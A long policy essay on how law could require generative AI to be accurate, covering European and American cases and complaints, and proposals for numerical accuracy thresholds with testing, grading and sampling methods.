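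OpenAI appealed against the fine and an accompanying order to run a publicity campaign, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges considered only the first of ten grounds of appeal, which was that the entire case should have gone to Ireland. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns that breaches from ChatGPT's launch period may now go unpunished.

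The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Italian decision was the only final one any European authority had issued about that period. It still credits the 2023 ban with some quick changes, including a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check. None of these product changes made an answer more likely to be true.

### The noyb complaints

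The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to get a ruling on accuracy through individual complaints. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, presumes this was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date, only block it on certain prompts.

The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) notes that the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it easier to believe. The group asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, retrain the model and pay a fine.

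By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version it had since improved with online search. The change made ChatGPT more accurate for people in Holmen's position, but noyb filed the complaint after it, so the complaint cannot have caused it. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to add search, which was to compete with Google. noyb still worried that the false data might remain inside the model. The GDPR also covers data that a company stores without showing anyone, though such data matters much less to Holmen's neighbours.

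Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement over the birth date before passing the case on, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* page still listed it as pending more than a year and a half after the filing. Holmen's complaint was with the Irish regulator in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. There is little sign that accuracy is a priority there. The regulator's review of its five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), groups its observations on the technology under six headings, such as transparency and children, none of which is accuracy.

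To prove a breach, a complainant would need the chatbot's output, proof that it was false, and some reason to think the company had not taken every reasonable step. The last is the hardest to show because the duty, like the American one on credit bureaus, concerns procedures more than results, and a company could point to its training, search tool and filter. The complainant may also first have to show that the statement is personal data. Jansen questions whether every invented statement about a real person is, and suggests that this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, the murder story about Holmen, which included his real home town, should count as personal data, but a poem in which he fights a dragon should not.

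### Advice in a newspaper and advice from a chatbot

A user in Europe who is physically hurt by a false answer will soon also be able to bring a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, though the injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. The directive expressly counts software as a product for the first time, and its recitals name AI systems. AI providers release new versions often, so most chatbots in use should fall under it before long.

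The recitals also contain a sentence that could undo much of this: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". They give the content of media files and e-books as examples. A chatbot is software that produces information, so a provider will argue that the directive does not cover the chatbot's answers, and a user will argue that producing those answers is the product's function.

The nearest precedent is case C-65/20, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2021 that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. At the end of 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone.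 The court reasoned that the advice was a service, that the printed paper was only its medium, and that the error did not concern the paper's own presentation or use.

If a chatbot wrote "hours" where it should have written "minutes", its provider would rely on *Krone*. The argument has some force, because in both cases the reader's injury comes from believing a sentence. But the court was applying the 1985 directive, which covered physical goods and electricity. It could separate the column from the newspaper because the newspaper would have been the same object with different words on it. A chatbot's answers are harder to separate from the chatbot. The new directive also treats some flows of information as part of a product, and gives the example of traffic data supplied to a navigation system. It would be odd if wrong traffic data could make a navigation system defective but wrong dosage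 instructions could never make a medical chatbot defective.

Users probably have the better argument when a company sells a chatbot for health advice, and a weaker one when a general chatbot gives a clear warning with its answer. The directive's test is the safety people are entitled to expect, which depends partly on how the company presents the product. Judges in different countries may well disagree until the Court of Justice rules.

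A claimant would need the conversation, medical evidence, and some evidence that the answer was less safe than people could expect. The directive makes the last of these easier to prove than it was for Mark Walters in Georgia, who lost partly because he could not show what a more careful company would have done. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. In most countries, a provider can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product, but that defence looks weak for hallucinations because every provider warns about them.

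The limits on which damage the directive covers matter more for truthfulness in general. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the homeowner who misses a subsidy because of a wrong date gets nothing. Most false answers do no physical harm. The directive is most likely to affect answers to health questions, where providers may improve their models or simply tell people to see a doctor. No case can yet show which they will do, because the directive does not yet apply.

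### A legal duty to tell the truth

Privacy law and product liability both depend on harm to a particular person. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford argue that this misses the main problem, which they call careless speech. They use the term for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Nobody intends to deceive, and each mistake may be trivial, but the harm builds up over years as the errors spread through science, education and public debate.

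For example, a chatbot might tell 100,000 students that historians agree on the cause of a war when they are divided among three explanations. No student could sue over that, and most would never find out, so they would remember an oversimplified account of the war.

Wachter and her colleagues looked for an existing duty to prevent careless speech in European human rights law, the AI Act, the Product Liability Directive and other legislation. They found only limited duties in particular sectors. They propose building a broader duty from the obligations that already bind people in science, education, archives and libraries, and from a German ruling that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The new duty would require providers of both general and specialised chatbots to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through "open, democratic processes".

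The obvious worry is who would decide what is true. China's draft rules of 2023 required content to be true, but the government that issued them censors accurate history, and a democratic government may also favour some facts over others. The proposal has a partial answer, because universities and libraries have duties to the truth and fulfil them through methods such as citation and peer review, without a ministry ruling on every lecture. But those methods depend on people who know the subject and care about their reputation among colleagues, and it is not obvious what would replace such people inside a company that answers billions of questions.

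Proof would also be difficult. If the harm is cumulative, one false answer proves very little, so a regulator would have to sample thousands of answers and set a numerical limit on errors. A provider could also comply by making its model vaguer. An answer with a hedge in every sentence contains little careless speech but is not much use to a student.

In the United States, the proposed duty could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. A duty limited to commercial products might be easier to defend in court, but a general duty of truth would be vulnerable. It is still only a proposal, so no one has had to change a model to comply with it. The proposal is probably most useful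 for describing a harm that lawsuits will not address.

### "Truth-seeking" models for the US government

The American government has adopted what sounds like a duty of truth for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Under the second, models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

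Apart from its title, the truth-seeking principle is quite sensible. It asks for accuracy and something close to calibration, and a model that stated a guess about someone's birthday as fact would violate it. But the order's examples show that it was written with politics in mind. One is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers. Public criticism of such images had already led Google to stop its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people in February 2024. Google fixed the feature and brought it back months later, well before the order existed.

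The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. Agencies must make the two principles a condition of their contracts for language models. They must obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training and limits, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum sets no error rate and names no benchmark, so an agency could in theory buy a model that gets a quarter of factual questions wrong, as long as the paperwork was in order and no users complained.

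Evidence of a breach would come from those user reports or from an agency's own tests. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system. Without a measure of truthfulness, the two sides would have to argue about whether a given number of wrong answers made a model untruthful. A vendor would correctly point out that every model makes mistakes, and the order directs officials to take technical limitations into account.

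The order may have influenced what companies measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, although both had been working on the subject earlier. The tests measured even-handedness, not whether a model gets dates and dosages right, so any effect the order had on providers concerned its second principle.

### Punishing false claims about accuracy

American consumer-protection law is more modest. It allows a company to sell an inaccurate product as long as the company doesn't misrepresent how accurate it is. The regulator doesn't need to choose an accuracy threshold because it can use the one the company advertised.

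Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product, which the company advertised as having a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In a settlement announced in September 2024, it agreed to explain what any such figures in its advertising meant and how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor check them. It also had to warn customers about harmful uses of its products.

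There was reason to doubt Pieces's claim of a severe error rate below one in 100,000. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe error, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support its claim, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries carefully checked against patients' records, with no severe errors. A hospital that reviewed 500 summaries and found no severe errors could only conclude that the rate was probably below one in 170. A company can also lower its rate by classifying fewer errors as severe.

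The FTC brings similar cases at federal level. In April 2025 it announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in independent testing the tool was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because its model had been trained mainly on academic writing. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and to write to its customers. DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 over FTC allegations that it had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

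Deception law is the easiest of these duties to enforce because the regulator in these cases only has to compare an advertisement with a test, and if the company never ran one, that is often enough to prove the case. It is also the easiest to satisfy without changing the model, since a company can delete the accuracy figure from its website. Legal research vendors did much the same when they backed away from promising hallucination-free citations. Neither the Texas settlement nor the Workado order required a more accurate product.

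Accuracy duties without a number can still help indirectly. If companies may only advertise figures they can support, a vendor with a low error rate can prove it and charge more, while a rival cannot make the same claim without evidence. That gives both a reason to improve. This works only if buyers insist on seeing a figure, and hospitals are more likely to do so than people using a free chatbot.

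Attorneys general are now testing a much broader version of the argument. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it gave dangerous medical advice, but also that it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

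A claim that a product is "safe" is much harder to test than a claim that it is "98% accurate". The states will presumably need internal records showing that OpenAI knew about problems it did not disclose. If they win, OpenAI will face pressure mainly to improve how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable users. A model could become much better at that and still make up facts, such as people's birthdays.

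### Bills that would create new liability

Some American legislators want the law to cover more than advertising. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken promise about the product. As in Europe, much would depend on whether a false answer counts as a defect. A plaintiff alleging a defective design would probably have to show that a safer one was reasonably available, and could cite a competitor's lower error rate as evidence.

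A bill introduced in New York would prevent a business from disclaiming liability when its chatbot gives a customer materially misleading or incorrect information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. This would cover the errors that European product law leaves out. The business could not defend itself by showing that it had told customers they were talking to a machine, but it could avoid liability by correcting the information and remedying the harm within 30 days of hearing about it.

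The New York bill puts the duty on whoever runs the chatbot and exempts developers that only license the technology. A bank using another company's model would be liable for the model's mistakes. It could respond by switching suppliers, adding a search of its own documents, or limiting the chatbot to questions about opening hours and branch addresses. Only the first two responses would create pressure to improve the answers.

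## Whether an accuracy threshold for generative AI could be written and enforced

A numerical threshold would settle some of the arguments that words like "appropriate" and "truthful" leave open, but someone would have to write the accuracy test. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese warned that performance standards can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. A chatbot's accuracy is difficult to define, measure and monitor.

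Suppose a law required that a chatbot sold for health advice give false answers to no more than 1% of questions about drug doses. Even for a rule this narrow, the drafters would have a lot to decide.

### Which questions, and whose answers

The test questions have to resemble the ones people will ask. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why this is easier for a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The program has one task, so testers know what to measure, can cover the likely cases and can expect other testers to get the same result. A general chatbot has no fixed task, and its performance also depends on how each business adapts it. Wang and Barocas recommend regulating particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models.

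Even within one subject, the mix of questions can greatly change the measured error rate. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models hallucinated 66.9% of their references to court precedents and 14.8% of their references to laws. At those rates, the same models would have an error rate of about 25% on a test with four references to laws for every reference to a precedent, and about 56% if the proportions were reversed.

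The wording of the questions matters too. A pharmacist might ask for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a child weighing 12 kilograms, while a parent might ask how much of the pink medicine is too much. Lou and Shin think it plausible that people without legal training get more hallucinations than lawyers, because they use everyday terms and often start from a mistaken idea of the law, which the model may accept. The dose test should therefore draw on real questions from users who have agreed to share them. It should also include a minimum proportion of questions about rare drugs, since mistakes about those can be just as dangerous.

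The drafters then need an answer key. For doses they could use the product information approved by drug regulators, but it changes over time and can differ between countries. Law has the same problem. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), whether a real case supports a claim depends partly on the jurisdiction and the date. So each answer in the key would need a country and a date. Specialists also sometimes have good reasons to prescribe doses outside the approved range, so providers should be able to challenge the key before a result counts against them. A fixed key would at least bring the test closer to the repeatability that Judge Peck demanded of crash tests.

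### What counts as an error

If the law counted errors per statement instead of per answer, a provider could halve the error rate of a ten-statement answer by adding ten obvious truths, such as "ibuprofen is a medicine." *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) warns about this incentive and suggests combining several measures.

The choice of what to count can also change which model looks best. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) compared four models on 510 contracts. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate, 50.9%, when only mistakes about clauses that the models had correctly found were counted. It had the highest rate, 65.5%, when clauses that the models had invented were counted too. The four models were within a few points of each other on both measures, so the rankings may not mean much, but a legal limit turns small differences into passes and failures. For drug doses, the simplest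 choice is to count questions, treating any answer that contains a false dose as one error and recording refusals separately.

Some errors are much worse than others. Telling a parent to give 50 millilitres instead of 5 could kill a child, while getting the year of a drug's approval wrong harms nobody. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 1 and calculating its penalty as

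penalty = (1 − accuracy)^a

If the exponent a is 1, ten half-truths that score 0.5 each add up to a penalty of 5, five times the penalty for one obvious falsehood. If a is 4, they add up to only 0.625. The formula does not measure harm, so a dose test would also need a list of errors that no number of correct answers could offset. Canada's caption score has no such list, so captions can pass with several false statements a minute.

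Drafters might also want to penalise confident errors more heavily, because readers are less likely to check them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured the share of legal cases in which a chatbot was wrong but rated its own confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2. This rate is a useful warning sign but would make a poor legal limit, because a provider could reduce it to zero by training its model never to report a confidence above 8, while users still got the same wrong answers.

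### How many answers to check

No regulator can check every answer, so it would have to estimate the error rate from a sample. The shortest test that can show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence uses 299 answers, all of which must be correct. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass slightly less than 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is about 0.0495.

A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the legal limit, would pass this test only about 22% of the time. A test with a larger sample can allow a few errors, so that fewer good models fail.

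| Answers checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 92% |

These figures assume independent answers. Asking 30 questions 100 times each would produce 3,000 answers but reveal little about the thousands of questions left out.

Retakes are also a problem, because a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would have about a 40% chance of passing the 299-answer test at least once in ten attempts. The law could prevent this by counting every attempt toward the final result.

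If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, which is reasonable for a major release. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers make small changes to their models almost weekly. Testing every weekly version would take about 13,000 hours a year, the work of roughly seven full-time pharmacists. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up might not.

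### Who grades the answers

Companies often save money by using a second language model as the grader. Suppose this grader catches every false answer but wrongly marks 2% of correct answers as false. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured error rate of about 3%, and nearly two-thirds of its recorded errors would be false alarms. A model that never made a mistake would have a measured error rate of 2% and fail any threshold set below that.

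Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to adjust the pass mark. If the grader catches a share c of false answers and wrongly rejects a share f of correct ones, a legal limit of α becomes

adjusted limit = f + (c − f) × α

In the example, this gives 2% + 98% × 1%, or 2.98%. But a regulator would have to estimate f and c by having people check some of the grader's decisions, then lower the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

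That uncertainty can cancel out the benefit of automatic grading. Suppose people check the grader on 1,000 correct answers, and the grader then marks 10,000 new ones. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the pass mark falls to about 2.2%, and a model with a true error rate of 0.5% passes only about a quarter of the time. If people instead checked 1,000 of the model's answers themselves, the model would pass 44% of the time. The grader makes the test worse here because its false alarms outnumber the model's actual errors. It would help considerably if its false-alarm rate were 0.1%.

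Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader also makes models look more alike. In their example, a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones would give a model with 90% accuracy a score of 84%, and one with 50% accuracy a score of 60%. A regulator can correct for this, but may not be able to use the same correction for different models. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), testers need to justify applying one estimate of a grader's errors to several models, since it may grade some more strictly than others.

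Human graders make mistakes too. Demir notes that the documented cases of false legal citations include judges' own orders. Two pharmacists could grade each answer separately, with a third settling disagreements. Training would also help, as it did for Canada's caption evaluators. The regulator should choose and pay the graders, because European carmakers got very favourable results from testing companies they paid.

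### Levy and Perl's certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for a numerical certificate. Levy and Perl argue that no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk in numbers or specifies how to verify it. This is a fair description of Europe and the United States, but it overlooks China's pass rates.

Levy and Perl's procedure has two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input changes the system must handle, ε. For a car's camera, ε might include glare and a scratched lens. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also allows some accidents in return for mobility.

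In the second stage, a tester checks whether the system meets the limit, using a method called RoMA and an extension called gRoMA:

1. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many small random changes to it within ε.
2. For each changed version, the tester records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong category.
3. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester uses the curve to calculate the chance that a random change would cause a mistake.
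4. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a safety margin. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The best part of the proposal is that it separates the two stages, because engineers can measure a failure rate but have no special authority to decide how many failures the public should accept. A regulator could also repeat the test without access to the model's internals and withdraw the certificate if the system failed. On small aviation networks, where the exact figures could be calculated, RoMA's estimates came within one percentage point of them.

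The safety margin, however, requires many more samples. It is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that Levy and Perl admit is very conservative. Showing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 results without a failure, fifty times as many as the simple test above. Their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. A margin of one in a billion would take more than two billion billion samples. They present the example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real braking system.

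The method suits chatbots much less well than cameras. It needs a fixed list of categories, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and open-ended answers have no such list. When researchers added random typos to the text they gave language models, the confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve, which the method's formal guarantee requires. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures in one exhaustive check.

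The larger problem is that RoMA measures stability rather than accuracy. It starts with inputs that the system already gets right and tests whether small changes would make it go wrong. A chatbot could get half of all doses wrong and still score well, because RoMA would test only the other half. Stability is worth testing, since a parent's spelling mistake shouldn't change a dose, but a truthfulness law would need a separate test of whether the original answers were right.

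### Whether a test can predict real use

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that no test before release can show how a language model will behave afterwards. They took 160 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, worded each in 20 slightly different ways, and put them to 11 models. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the wording, and for one it varied by 20. Engineers understand the physics of car crashes well enough to predict that a car that survives a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should also survive one at 50, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models.

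The experiment is limited because it tested refusals rather than factual accuracy, and all the models were fairly small. Another language model graded the responses, so some of the variation might have come from the grader.

A regulator can estimate a model's error rate without knowing how the model works, just as an opinion poll can predict an election without explaining how people decide to vote, as long as the sample resembles the voters. For questions about doses, the regulator could test the model on a random sample of real questions in users' own words. The estimate would apply only to that kind of question and that version of the model, so testing would have to continue after release. Stanovsky and colleagues want something close to this for high-risk uses, with human oversight combined with audits of real outputs. Human oversight alone would be a weak safeguard, since lawyers have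 signed filings that cited invented cases.

### True statements that mislead

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object to accuracy as the goal. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate can leave users worse off, partly because people check a system less when they trust it more. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong and users catch 80% of the errors, so that 2% of all answers mislead them. If the error rate falls to 3% but users catch only 10% of the errors, 2.7% of all answers mislead them.

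This could well happen, but it wouldn't last if accuracy kept improving. At an error rate of 1%, even users who never checked anything would be misled by only 1% of answers. The paradox is therefore a good reason to set a strict limit, or to keep warnings prominent until a model can meet one, but not to tolerate more errors.

The other part of their argument, that a response can mislead without containing a false statement, is harder to answer. It can leave something out, present one side of a debate as the consensus or steer the user toward a product. For example, a chatbot could recommend an expensive branded painkiller without mentioning the identical generic. An accuracy test would not catch this, and a provider under pressure to avoid false statements might mislead users in these ways more often.

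A narrow test can catch some omissions. For example, the answer key for a question about dosage could require a warning about liver disease, and the grader could count a missing warning as an error. Evans and colleagues also suggest that users ask a follow-up question, such as whether a day's research would change their mind. If the chatbot had hidden something important, it would then have to admit it or state a clear falsehood, which the rule covers, but this helps only users who think to ask. An accuracy limit is only a minimum requirement, so hidden advertising needs its own rule.

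### Disputed facts, free speech and state power

Evans and colleagues would let an AI system take almost any position on questions that divide experts, such as how minimum wages affect employment, as long as it expressed suitable uncertainty. It could not say flatly that a high minimum wage never reduces employment, but it could say that the evidence seems to point that way and that many economists disagree. They recognise that providers might respond by hedging everything, but expect users to find this irritating and choose other products. That seems right for film recommendations, but providers might still hedge medical or legal answers, where a mistake could be expensive.

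A test could also exclude disputed questions. The law would then do nothing about false certainty on economics or history, but regulators would not have to decide who was right.

A general duty of truth would be vulnerable to free speech challenges in American courts. A rule about doses in a product sold for health advice would be easier to defend, because it would serve a specific safety purpose and would not touch political opinions. A voluntary scheme would be safer still from such challenges. Evans and colleagues describe one in which an independent body tests AI systems and lets those that pass display a certificate, while anyone can still offer uncertified systems.

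Any official list of true answers also gives power to whoever writes it, as in China. To limit this danger, Evans and colleagues suggest having several independent bodies judge truthfulness, basing decisions on evidence instead of precedent, and allowing an AI system to contradict the official answer if it says it is doing so.

These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts and a free press, but a government that wanted to censor chatbots would not adopt them. The best protection is probably to keep the subject narrow and to publish the questions and answer key after each test. Pharmacists around the world could then point out a false dose in the answer key, and journalists would notice if questions about an election appeared in a test about medicines.

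### A threshold for one use

An accuracy threshold for answers about drug doses could be written with existing methods. Most of the answer key already exists, experts mostly agree on it, and a program could generate thousands of questions by varying the drug and the patient's age, weight and kidney function. No comparable key covers everything people ask a general chatbot.

The drafters would still have to decide which company must pass the test. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the company that adapts it knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. They would divide responsibility according to what each company knows and can control. In a test on doses, the company selling the health chatbot could have to pass with the finished product. The developer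 could be required to disclose known faults and give notice before changing the model.

The main weakness of a rule covering only specialised products is that it would miss the many conversations in which people ask general chatbots about medicines. If the rule covered every chatbot, some providers would stop answering these questions and tell users to ask a pharmacist. The law can set conditions for offering dose advice, but it can hardly force a company to offer it.

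### Paired limits on errors and refusals

Performance standards often fail because they focus on a single goal. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine containers. American regulators first required only that the containers be hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to also require that adults be able to open them.

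A limit on false answers needs to be paired with a limit on withholding answers, similar to China's limit on refusing legitimate questions. Suppose a law requires that no more than 5% of a model's answers be wrong and that the model answer at least 75% of all questions correctly. The table applies this law to the earlier model with 100 questions, first when it answers everything, then when it answers only the questions it is surest of, and finally after research has raised its confidence on the 25 middling questions to 95%.

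| Version | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 79 | 21 | 21% | Fail |
| Abstains when unsure | 57 | 3 | 5% | Fail |
| Improved, and abstains when unsure | 80.75 | 4.25 | 5% | Pass |

A model can't pass just by guessing or by declining to answer, so the provider has to improve it or withdraw it. Such a standard would have been hard for real models to meet in autumn 2026. If a law had required 65% right and no more than 10% of answers false on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon would have failed because it got too few questions right, and Claude Fable 5.1 because it gave too many false answers.

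A provider could still game paired limits by refusing hard questions and answering easy ones. Separate minimums for common and rare drugs would make this harder.

### Hidden questions and audits of real use

Providers should not see the test questions in advance, but a chatbot normally runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider receives each question when the regulator asks it. The regulator would therefore need new questions for every round. If it tested all providers in the same week each month, with 3,000 questions each time, it would need 36,000 a year. A program could produce that many questions about doses, but questions that experts have to write by hand would be very expensive. The regulator could make the test harder for a provider to recognise by buying access through ordinary accounts.

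Auditing real conversations avoids having to guess what people will ask. Evans and colleagues suggest searching the first few hundred conversations after a release, if the users consent. Since it takes 299 perfect answers to show an error rate below 1%, a few hundred conversations could reveal a serious problem but rarely prove that a good model met the limit. Users who agree to share medical questions may also differ from those who don't. Real questions also often leave out the child's weight, and the right response is then to ask for it.

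An audit works best as a check on the test. If a chatbot got 0.5% of test questions wrong but 4% of real ones, the regulator would know that either the test questions were unrealistic or the provider had gamed them. The audit result should override the test result, whereas readings from Europe's fuel meters don't override cars' test results.

### Levels tied to the best current model

A fixed limit soon becomes too easy to meet or turns out to be impossible. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that moves with the technology. They would penalise "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such. To test for negligence, an evaluator could put the same question to similar systems. In their example, an AI system selling hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they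 block only one type. The claim was negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have described the hats more accurately or said they did not know.

The comparison does not depend on how capable the seller's own system is, so a company could not excuse its errors by using a weaker model. It also requires no proof of intent or harm, which makes it broader than defamation law. But if every system made the same mistake, none would count as negligent. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though they acknowledge the cost.

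A regulator could set the error limit at, say, twice the error rate of the best model. If the best model got 0.4% of doses wrong, the limit would be 0.8%, and it would fall to 0.4% once the best model reached 0.2%. Only models that answer enough questions should count as the best. Otherwise, a model that made few errors because it answered almost nothing would set the limit for everyone.

A limit that moved with the state of the art, as the AI Act's standard does, would mostly force weaker providers to catch up. It could still give the leaders a small incentive to improve, because each improvement would tighten the limit their competitors had to meet.

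### A defence for firms that meet the standard

The law could also reward companies that pass an accuracy test by protecting them from some lawsuits. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a benchmark in court, as accepted risk levels have in aviation and medicine, but they leave the details to others. This protection would attract providers to a voluntary test, particularly small providers that struggle to buy insurance.

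A complete defence would be too generous. If people asked a chatbot ten million questions about doses a year and it got 1% wrong, 100,000 answers would be false, and people harmed by them could recover nothing from the provider. The provider would also have no legal reason to improve once it had met the threshold.

A better rule would treat passing the test as evidence of reasonable care that an injured person could rebut. For example, a parent whose child was harmed could still win by showing that the provider knew its chatbot confused two drugs with similar names and had not fixed the problem. The protection should not apply if the provider submitted a different version for the test than the one it released, or hid its own results.
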